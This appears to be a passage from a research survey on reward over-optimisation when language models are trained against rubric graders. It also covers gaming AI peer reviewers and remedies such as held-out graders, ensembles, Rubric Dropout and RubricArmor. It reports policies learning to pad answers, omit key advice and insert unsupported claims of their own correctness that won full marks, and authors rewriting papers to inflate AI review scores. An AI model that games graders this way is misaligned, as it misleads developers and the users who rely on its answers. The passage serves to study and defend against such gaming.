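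Exploitation was no milder when it began late. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without any bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. The first 400 steps of that run would have given a developer little warning. The two runs without exploitation may have been too short for it to appear, because the model rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

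The team also built an agent that looked for exploitation using only the training logs. It located the start of the exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the layout run, where the feature spread most slowly.

The rubric judge in this experiment is also a language model with its own biases. The comparison measures the damage from the added bias, not the judge's total error.

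### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can train a worse policy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this most clearly, in medical consultation. The team trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical questions with rubrics, using the usual reward, a weighted sum of the criteria met. They then tested it on HealthBench with two sets of criteria.

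One set of criteria is specific to each question and resembles the training rubrics. The team calls the score on this set coverage, and it is the score researchers normally report. The other set contains criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. The score on this set, which the team calls appropriateness, measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores, so a difference between them must come from the criteria, not the judge.

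Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness had already fallen by 20 points after 50 steps. An eight-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Two language models also compared the answers without a rubric or labels showing which model wrote them. Among the pairs where each judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

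When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the higher scores of worse answers to the rubric's weighted sum. For example, a rubric for chest pain might have ten equally weighted criteria, four of them about the emergency, including telling the patient to call an ambulance. A long answer that meets every criterion except the ambulance one would score 0.9, while a short answer that meets only the four emergency criteria would score 0.4, even though it could save the patient's life.

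The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad s_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every criterion in group } k \text{ holds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$. Before training starts, a language model groups the criteria and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all credit for the group.

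Grouping makes the hard criteria more valuable. Suppose the policy meets three of the emergency criteria 90% of the time each and the ambulance criterion 10% of the time, all independently. With a simple sum, a 10-percentage-point improvement on any criterion adds 0.01 to the expected reward. With the four grouped, the same improvement adds $0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 0.029$ for the ambulance criterion, but only $0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.003$ for one of the easy criteria.

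The team compared ProRubric with several other changes:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, larger weights for critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
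| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

How the grader combines the criteria clearly matters. Grouping them without changing their wording raised appropriateness by almost nine points, while changing their weights or shortening the answers had almost no effect. In medicine, letting the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric, without any grouping. The evidence is therefore stronger for not rewarding each criterion separately than for grouping them.

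ProRubric also recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost through training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to the fact that group scores are still added together. In the chest-pain example, with groups of four, three and three criteria, the long answer that omits the ambulance scores 0.6 and the short one still scores 0.4. But the version with a single group has no group scores to add, and it did no better on appropriateness, so something else must account for much of the remaining loss.

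Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In the rubrics they analysed, 90% of the weight was for content that an answer should contain, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. Listing ten facts that a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or wrong.

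The medical run with the strong grader shows a similar reversal. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of the questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Still, overall quality fell less than half as much as it did with the weak grader.

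No clinicians scored the answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. On a separate set of physician-labelled answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it did worse on complex answers. The fall in appropriateness is too large for this to explain.

The evidence that training did the same damage is less clear in science, which is closer to research. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 29 in medicine, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. In the comparisons without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's science answers in 90% of decided pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in only 1%, so at least one of these judges must be badly wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel also leaned towards the untrained model in science, where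 the model trained with the strong grader won 38% of comparisons.

### What the trained models learned to write

Answers changed in four main ways. They became longer, gained needless detail, and covered more points without showing which mattered, and some began to include assurances of their own quality.

Length is the easiest change to notice. The model trained on the weighted sum wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, even though the reward penalised very long answers. But shortening its answers by 42% left appropriateness almost unchanged, so a length limit mostly leaves the underlying problem in place. Similarly, Goel and colleagues limited research plans to 750 words, but the plans still became needlessly complex.

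Needless detail is hard to penalise because it can be correct and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what raised the reward by editing the untrained model's answers and scoring them again. Adding sound material that no criterion required raised the reward by 23 points out of 100 in medicine and 11 in science, but lowered a separate score for avoiding redundancy by 25 to 38 points. The science criteria set demanding tasks, such as deriving a threshold energy from a stated principle. Merely naming a relevant item usually didn't change the reward, but elaborating on it raised the reward.

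In medicine, naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer without changing its meaning could shift it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. A policy could therefore omit the key advice, name one extra checklist item and still gain about six points. Developers can look for this weakness before training, since the check needs only the grader and some edited answers.

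The fourth change, unsupported assurance, is the crudest. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that rewarded self-praise on purpose, found in *OPD Before RL* that it emerged on its own. They trained a small model to imitate answers to science questions that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then applied reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the grader. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers for describing their own correctness, structure or compliance.

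One question required a derivation in statistical physics. One model's answer included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long, contained the full derivation and met the rubric's criteria, and the grader gave it full marks. A differently trained model's answer, which set out the relevant equations, scored 0.648.

The team had the same grader rescore the flagged answers, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost an average of 0.57 each. The grader could detect the missing content but hadn't checked for it until instructed to.

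The problem also depended on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. A model that first learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on its own answers, and then went through the same reinforcement learning, made such claims in only 1.7% of cases. Its score barely changed on regrading.

### How much rewriting raises a paper's score

CycleReviewer overrated papers from a model that had trained on its scores. Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's score without training a model. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 without adding new experiments. AI reviewers scored both versions. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, the average score rose by 0.45 on a ten-point scale.

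For comparison, human reviewers in 2024 scored accepted ICLR papers 0.9 points above the average submission, though AI reviewers may use the scale differently. Most of the edits were stylistic, adding cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". Some edits went beyond style, and Baumann and colleagues judged these to be mostly interpretations that the results didn't support.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a larger test on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences on language technology. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and edited it in response, repeating this ten times. It also scored the unedited papers repeatedly, to measure how much the scores changed by chance.

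| Editing | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any change that might help | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Hatzel and colleagues report that cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose with no editing, so the real effect is modest. It was larger for papers that the conferences had rejected, of which 42% scored higher after cosmetic edits and 19% scored lower. Allowing any change worked less well overall, perhaps because new claims about methods contradicted the rest of the paper.

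Hatzel and colleagues found no significant effect from instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues, but this may not be a failed replication. They had removed wording that might have encouraged changes of substance, and they used one model as both editor and reviewer. They also required p < 0.001. The result (p = 0.012) would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05, although the effect was very small. Together, the two studies suggest that rewriting can raise scores, but that the size of the gain depends heavily on the reviewing model and the instructions.

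Automated review scores vary by chance. Hatzel and colleagues had four open models review each paper three times with identical instructions, and at least one of the three scores differed for 41% of papers. An author who can request several reviews and keep the best one can therefore get a higher score without editing the paper.

A rewritten paper deserves its higher score if people also prefer the new version. Neither study had people review the edited papers. In *LLM-REVal*, human judges agreed that revisions based on AI reviews had improved papers, so part of the gain in score from rewriting may reflect real improvement.

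In *LLM-REVal*, AI reviewers preferred machine-written papers, but human judges did not. When the AI reviewers scored two papers on the same topic, the machine-written one scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human-written one in 26%, even though the agent that wrote the machine-written papers had predicted its results instead of running experiments. *LLM-REVal* attributes the preference largely to writing style. The AI reviewers also kept giving low scores to some human-written papers that discuss risks or fairness, even after several revisions, while people considered those papers valuable.

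### Reviewers that agree too much

An author who fools one human reviewer may still face others who notice different things. AI reviewers offer less of this protection. To measure how similar reviews are, Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical.

Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81 across the 60 papers, compared with 0.88 for AI reviews. The difference was larger for reviews of different papers, where similarity was 0.47 for humans, 0.55 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1%.

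The effect was much weaker in the reviews that ICLR 2026 actually received. A detection program labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. These had an average similarity across papers of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Conference reviewers use many models and prompts, and the detector may have missed some AI reviews, either of which would narrow the gap.

Similar wording wouldn't matter much if the scores were independent, but they aren't. AI reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.49 and with human scores at only 0.15. Human reviewers hardly agreed with one another either, at 0.14 in the same study according to Hatzel and colleagues, so a single AI reviewer predicted a person's score about as well as another person did. The difference appears when we average several reviewers. If each pair has the correlation given above, the average of $k$ AI reviewers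 correlates with one human reviewer at

$$0.15\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + 0.49(k-1)}}$$

This figure is 0.18 for three AI reviewers and never exceeds 0.21, however many we add. Three human reviewers reach 0.21 by the same calculation, and adding more would raise it further. The correlations are rough because they come from few papers, but they show how little an extra AI reviewer adds when it shares the others' errors. The same concern applies to any panel of AI judges, including the three models that judged Scientific Thinker's ideas and the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their reference.

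Human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 papers that had both human and AI reviews. A random accepted paper had a higher average score than a random rejected one 82% of the time with human scores and 71% with AI scores. Part of this gap is probably because people wrote most of the reviews, so the human averages usually include more scores.

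AI scores may not be much more accurate than giving every paper the same score. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, the most accurate combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, while giving every paper a 2.5 missed by 0.68.

### A game between authors and reviewers

If AI reviewers reward a certain kind of paper, authors have a reason to produce more of it, and the extra papers may push overworked reviewers to rely on AI even more. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback mathematically, starting from evidence that automated reviewers can accept papers with invented experiments.

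Authors in the model choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick judgement based on superficial signs of quality. People and AI systems can both follow any of these strategies. If $x$ is the share of authors who aim at acceptance and $y$ is the share of quick reviews, then

$$D_A = \alpha + \beta y, \qquad D_R = \gamma + \kappa x$$

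$D_A$ is how much more an author gains by aiming at acceptance than by exploring, and $D_R$ is how much more a reviewer gains by being quick than by being careful. The strategy that gains more becomes more common. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly quick reviewing favours acceptance-oriented work, and $\kappa$ measures how much such work adds to reviewers' load.

Liu and colleagues prove that two opposite outcomes are stable if $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are both positive and

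$$\alpha < 0 < \alpha + \beta, \qquad \gamma < 0 < \gamma + \kappa$$

Exploring is more rewarding than aiming at acceptance when all reviews are careful, but less rewarding when all are quick. Likewise, careful reviewing is more rewarding than quick reviewing when all authors explore, but less rewarding when none do. The two stable outcomes are that everyone explores and reviews carefully, or that everyone aims at acceptance and reviews quickly.

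In a made-up example, an accepted paper is worth 10 to its author. Careful reviewers accept 40% of exploratory papers and 30% of acceptance-oriented ones, while quick reviewers accept 25% and 45%, respectively. Producing an acceptance-oriented paper also saves the author 0.4. The author's net gain from aiming at acceptance is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$ with only careful reviews and $0.4 + 2 = 2.4$ with only quick ones. So $\alpha$ is −0.6 and $\beta$ is 3, and aiming at acceptance benefits the author once quick reviews exceed $0.6/3 = 20\%$ of the total.

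For reviewers, let $\gamma = -1$ and $\kappa = 2$, so that they do better by reviewing quickly once more than half of authors aim at acceptance. A community above both thresholds moves towards the bad outcome, and one below both moves towards the good one. If a community is above only one threshold, the outcome depends on how far it is from each and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster.

Small reforms can fail in this model. Careful reviewing has a higher payoff than quick reviewing only while fewer than 50% of authors aim at acceptance. If a conference rewards careful reviewing with an extra 0.5, that threshold rises to 75%. This could move a community near the boundary to the good outcome, but if all authors already aim at acceptance, quick reviewing still has the higher payoff. An extra reward of more than 1 would give careful reviewing the higher payoff whatever authors do. If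 AI made acceptance-oriented papers easier to produce, raising their payoff by more than another 0.6, authors would do better by writing them even when every review was careful, and the good outcome would no longer be stable.

All this is theoretical. Liu and colleagues say that their model describes a warning mechanism and doesn't forecast outcomes at any conference, and they chose the simulation inputs for illustration. The gains from rewriting make a positive $\beta$ plausible, since AI reviewers responded to changes that careful readers might ignore. Estimating $\beta$ would require both careful and quick reviewers to judge the same exploratory and acceptance-oriented papers. $\kappa$ could be zero or negative if conferences recruited enough extra reviewers or made claims easier to check. The basic model also assumes that a paper's chance of acceptance doesn't depend on the competition,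 although real conferences have limited places.

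## Ways to limit over-optimisation during training

A developer has more control over a training run than a conference has over its authors and reviewers. Most remedies reduce grader error but not rater error, which needs other remedies. They work either by stopping training before the policy has exploited the grader too far or by making the grader harder to exploit.

### Stopping when a held-out grader diverges

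The simplest remedy is to use a checkpoint of the policy saved before the training grader's scores diverged from a held-out grader's, as Goel and colleagues did at step 100. The training score alone won't show when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training score was highest at or very near the end, even in the two runs where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

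The main cost is the second grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against GPT-4o-mini and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, so they ran the check only once every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues' cheaper signal needs only the policy's own probabilities, and in every run it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It is a useful but rough guide, since a policy can get much worse in 100 steps.

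A held-out grader stops being independent once anyone acts on its scores. Using it to choose the best of ten checkpoints is best-of-n selection against the grader, with n equal to 10. If the ten are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen checkpoint will be no worse than the others, but its score will be about 3 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if neighbouring checkpoints share the same errors, as they probably do.

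The problem grows if the developer also uses the held-out grader to choose the learning rate, the instructions and the rubric over dozens of runs, because each choice favours whatever that grader overrates. To estimate the final policy's quality fairly, the developer needs another measure that influenced none of these choices. In Goel and colleagues' study, the experts provided that measure.

Stopping rules are hardest to apply to the strongest models. Yang and colleagues' largest policy had 8 billion parameters and Mahmoud and colleagues' had 32 billion, so a leading commercial model could check them. A company training the strongest model has no stronger one to check it with. It could use an equally strong model, but the two may make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as those experts agree with one another,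 but they don't rule out errors that the panel shares with the training graders.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs. This approach does not need a stronger grader, but they tested it on biases they had planted themselves. Asking experts is still the most convincing check for a frontier model.

### How far expert time goes

Goel and colleagues' experts had 45 minutes for each comparison, so 225 hours bought 300 comparisons. Suppose a developer has the same budget and measures a checkpoint by how often experts prefer its plans to the starting model's. If the comparisons are independent and the true win rate $p$ is near one half, the standard error for $n$ comparisons is

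$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

or about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether one checkpoint beats the starting model by a useful margin. But it can't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better. If the developer spreads the budget over five checkpoints, each gets 60 comparisons and the standard error rises to about 6.5 points.

To find a decline, the developer has to compare two of these uncertain win rates, and the standard error of the difference is $6.5 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 9 points. A real fall of ten points would be statistically significant only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, the developer would need about 390 comparisons for each checkpoint, which would take nearly 600 hours for two checkpoints.

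It is optimistic to assume that the comparisons are independent. Goel and colleagues had three experts judge the plans for each of 100 goals, and people who look at the same two plans will often agree for the same reasons. If verdicts on the same goal correlate at 0.2, the standard error for all 300 comparisons rises from 2.9 to 3.4 points. The correlation was probably small in that study because the experts disagreed often, but comparisons from a single expert with strong tastes could be much less informative.

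A better use of the 225 hours is to have an AI grader pick two candidate checkpoints, then have experts directly compare the plans those checkpoints produce. If experts prefer the later checkpoint's plans only 40% of the time, 300 comparisons give more than a 90% chance of detecting the decline.

### Limits on KL divergence

The KL penalty also addresses grader error, as a small example shows. Suppose the starting model writes three kinds of plan equally often. Vague plans score 0 and have a quality of 0, focused plans score 1 and have a quality of 3, and padded plans score 2 and have a quality of 1. The best policy under a penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies each plan's original probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the plan's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

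| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of padded plans | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 51% | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 1.98 | 1.04 |

A moderate penalty improves the plans, because the ones the policy stops writing are mostly vague. With a weak penalty, padded plans also replace the focused ones, and quality drops below its starting level. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the loss from optimising an imperfect score instead of the true reward grows as the score's errors grow and as the penalty shrinks. But choosing $\beta$ well requires the quality column, which the developer can't see.

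The experimental evidence on penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty had no more benefit than stopping training early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which made the results look better than they were. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

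In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a penalty of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation against a single reward model but significantly reduced performance. Goel and colleagues' small policy did better with no penalty. Kwa and colleagues' proofs imply that no penalty is reliable if the grader makes very large errors often enough.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that a recalibrated reward curbed exploitation even with the penalty set to zero. However, the tasks had requirements that a program can check, and the starting model still helped to calculate the reward, so the result doesn't show that a research agent could safely be trained without a penalty.

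One reason for the conflict may be that a penalty holds back useful changes along with harmful ones. Aouad and colleagues' bound ties the useful amount of divergence to the number of comparisons the grader was trained on, but a language model that grades by following a rubric has no such number. The penalty takes little compute, since it only requires running the starting model on each output. It is a poor substitute for checking the policy, but it makes sense as a precaution when nobody can check often.

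### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an output that one scores too highly may get a more accurate score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests three ways to combine the scores of five reward models that differ only in the random seed used to train them. The combined score is either the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

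Suppose all five models give plan A a score of 2, while plan B gets 1 from four models and 6 from the other. Both plans have a mean of 2. The lowest score is 2 for A and 1 for B. B's scores have a variance of 4, so subtracting half the variance from the mean leaves A at 2 and lowers B to 0. Using either the lowest score or the variance-adjusted mean therefore penalises B because the models disagree about it.

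The experiment follows Gao and colleagues' design. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, neither taking the lowest score nor applying the variance penalty led to over-optimisation. Taking the mean also avoided it when the labels were clean, but not when the team deliberately made a quarter of them wrong. With these noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 75% over a single reward model.

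Over-optimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the lowest score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't end it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, are less optimistic. For each task, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained models five times each on human preferences, producing 25 reward models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same outputs.

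Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model. But neither kind stopped the policy from exploiting mistakes that every member made. For example, summaries were too short when the policy was rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when it was rewarded for overall quality. An assistant trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

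The arithmetic explains why. If each of $k$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five reward models cuts the variance of the error by 80% if the models' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the cut is only 40%, and it can't exceed 50% however many models are added. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the trained policy's reward converges on the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of reward models in the average, $n$, grows. This convergence is only possible if the models' errors cancel out.

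Pretraining five models to make an ensemble diverse takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves compute by putting several small scoring layers on top of one shared model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the members of such an ensemble will share many errors. Ensembles also can't reduce rater error, because every member learns from the same experts.

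### Rubric Dropout

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a trick that satisfies one criterion is rewarded every time. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, makes such tricks less reliable. At each training step, it removes a new random share of the criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. All outputs for the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

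The method needs no extra calls to the grader, which marks every criterion anyway. It also doesn't change which outputs training favours on average, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. What changes is the noise. If a criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and an output beats the group's average on it by $\delta_k$, removing each criterion with probability $f$ gives the output's total lead a variance of

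$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one plan leads the group by 4 points on one heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria removed at random, both plans lead by 2 points on average. But the first plan loses its entire lead half the time, and the second only one time in 16, so training gets a steadier signal from plans that are better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

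They trained Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, whose rubrics had nearly 30 criteria on average. They then tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research. In the ordinary medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240 and then fell while the training judge's score kept rising. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model:

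| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak score but slowed the decline. By step 600, the score in science had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The training judge's score on the full rubric was about the same either way, so slower learning alone doesn't explain the smaller fall.

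Stopping training at the right time would have helped much more than dropout did. The ordinary science policy scored 67.5 at its peak, about ten points more than the dropout policy averaged late in training. Dropout is more useful as a safeguard for developers who can't tell when the peak occurs.

The medical gains may also be partly chance. Yang and colleagues trained nearly every version only once. The exception was the four-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria removed, which scored 26.2 late in one run and 23.1 in the other. Without dropout, the score was 23.2. The paper's reported gain of 3.0 points comes from the better run, and the other run shows no gain. The seven-point gain in science is harder to explain by chance, because every dropout run there beat the ordinary run of the same size.

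Rubrics often repeat the same requirement, which weakens ordinary dropout. If three criteria all require an answer to mention the same fact, removing half the criteria at random removes all three only about one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole. In the reported comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout under the stronger judge. However, the 2.8-point gain compares Block Dropout's 25.9 with an ordinary dropout run that scored 23.1, and the other ordinary dropout run scored slightly higher than both, at 26.2.

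Nobody seems to have tried Rubric Dropout on research plans. Goel and colleagues' rubrics have only ten criteria, so removing half would leave five, and those five could more easily miss something essential. In the medical tests, removing 60% gave a lower score than removing none. Dropout also can't make up for criteria missing from the original rubric.

### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses missing and vague criteria by looking for a rubric's weaknesses before training starts. Its method, RubricArmor, first has a language model write a rubric for a task and then repeats two steps.

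In the attack step, a model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion in the rubric but fail the task. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the alleged flaw is real and serious. In the repair step, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

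In the paper's simplest example, the question is about the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. For a research agent, the attack might be a plan that includes all the required comparisons but uses scans in which every sick patient comes from one hospital. A repaired rubric could require the plan to test whether the scanner alone predicts the disease.

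Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out a bad answer, perhaps because some of the flaws weren't real and the repairs penalised good answers.

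The team then used rubrics for 2,000 everyday requests to train three small policies. RubricArmor's policies did best on 13 of 15 measures, though often by a small margin. On one benchmark that corrects for length, the smallest policy won 24.3% of comparisons with a reference model, while the best rival method won 22.8%. For the strongest policy, the figures were 42.4% and 42.2%.

Yang and colleagues call this "indirect evidence" that RubricArmor reduces exploitation. Direct evidence would require tracking both the training score and an independent score during training. The training grader and the benchmark judge were both versions of GPT-4.1, so they may share preferences. The method takes up to seven rounds of model calls for each rubric, although more than half of the rubrics stopped changing early.

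Developers could use RubricArmor together with ProRubric, the remedy for medical rubrics, because RubricArmor changes what the criteria require and ProRubric changes how they add up. Neither can supply knowledge that is missing from the models. If neither the attacking model nor the judge has learned that scanners leave traces in images, the gap in the rubric will remain, and a policy may find it by trial and error.

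### Fresh expert labels

Collecting new expert ratings during training directly corrects the grader's lack of data on the trained policy's outputs, which the earlier remedies only work around. The developer trains the policy for a while, has experts rate its current outputs, updates the grader and continues. For example, if the grader had been trained only on plans with up to four control experiments, a few ratings of plans with nine would correct it.

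Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the developer splits a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain in gold score becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the coefficients of the original curve, not the penalty weight. With the made-up values from before, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a policy trained against one reward model has lost all its gain by $d = 7.4$ (a KL divergence of 55). With four stages, the formula gives a gain of 5.1 at the same distance.

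That figure was calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages are very short. They also point out that new labels don't reduce the part of the error that comes from selecting outputs that scored well by luck.

The main obstacle is the expert time needed. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. At 45 minutes each, 2,000 comparisons would take 1,500 hours, and four stages would take 6,000. Correcting an existing grader should need fewer labels than training one from scratch, especially if experts concentrate on outputs where two graders disagree. If the grader follows a rubric, the equivalent of collecting new labels is adding criteria during training as new weaknesses appear,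 which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step.

### Helping experts find flaws

Fresh labels also contain the experts' mistakes, including any that the policy has learned to exploit. Reducing these mistakes means changing the conditions in which experts judge.

Giving experts more time helps only if they spend it on checks that could reveal a flaw. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still approved more of the wrong ones. By contrast, Gupta and Pruthi's experts were asked specifically to look for copied ideas, and they found a match that earlier reviewers had missed.

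Slower judgements are worth the extra time if they remove enough bias. Suppose quick 45-minute comparisons overstate a policy's win rate by 10 points, and slow 90-minute ones overstate it by 4. In 225 hours, experts can make 300 quick comparisons or 150 slow ones, with standard errors of 2.9 and 4.1 points. The typical total error is $\sqrt{10^2 + 2.9^2} = 10.4$ points for the quick comparisons and $\sqrt{4^2 + 4.1^2} = 5.7$ for the slow ones. The slow comparisons would give a much more accurate estimate with half as many judgements, though the developer would have to know the biases to be sure.

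Giving reviewers access to evidence has the clearest measured effect. When Si and colleagues' reviewers could see the results of the AI's ideas, the average score for effectiveness fell by almost two points, but producing those results took about 100 hours of work per idea. Raw data, code and logs take less work to provide, and an expert who opens the hospital dataset might notice the scanner problem in minutes.

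The agent's own account of its work is less reliable evidence than the data, and it may have misled the models that Sun and colleagues tested. Human experts may be harder to mislead, but it seems safer to show them the data before the agent's account.

AI critiques can save expert time. A second model reads the plan and lists possible flaws, and the expert checks each one. For example, it is much easier for an expert to confirm that all the positive scans came from one machine than to think of checking this unprompted. The human participants in Sun and colleagues' study could use an AI assistant, but the results don't show how much it contributed.

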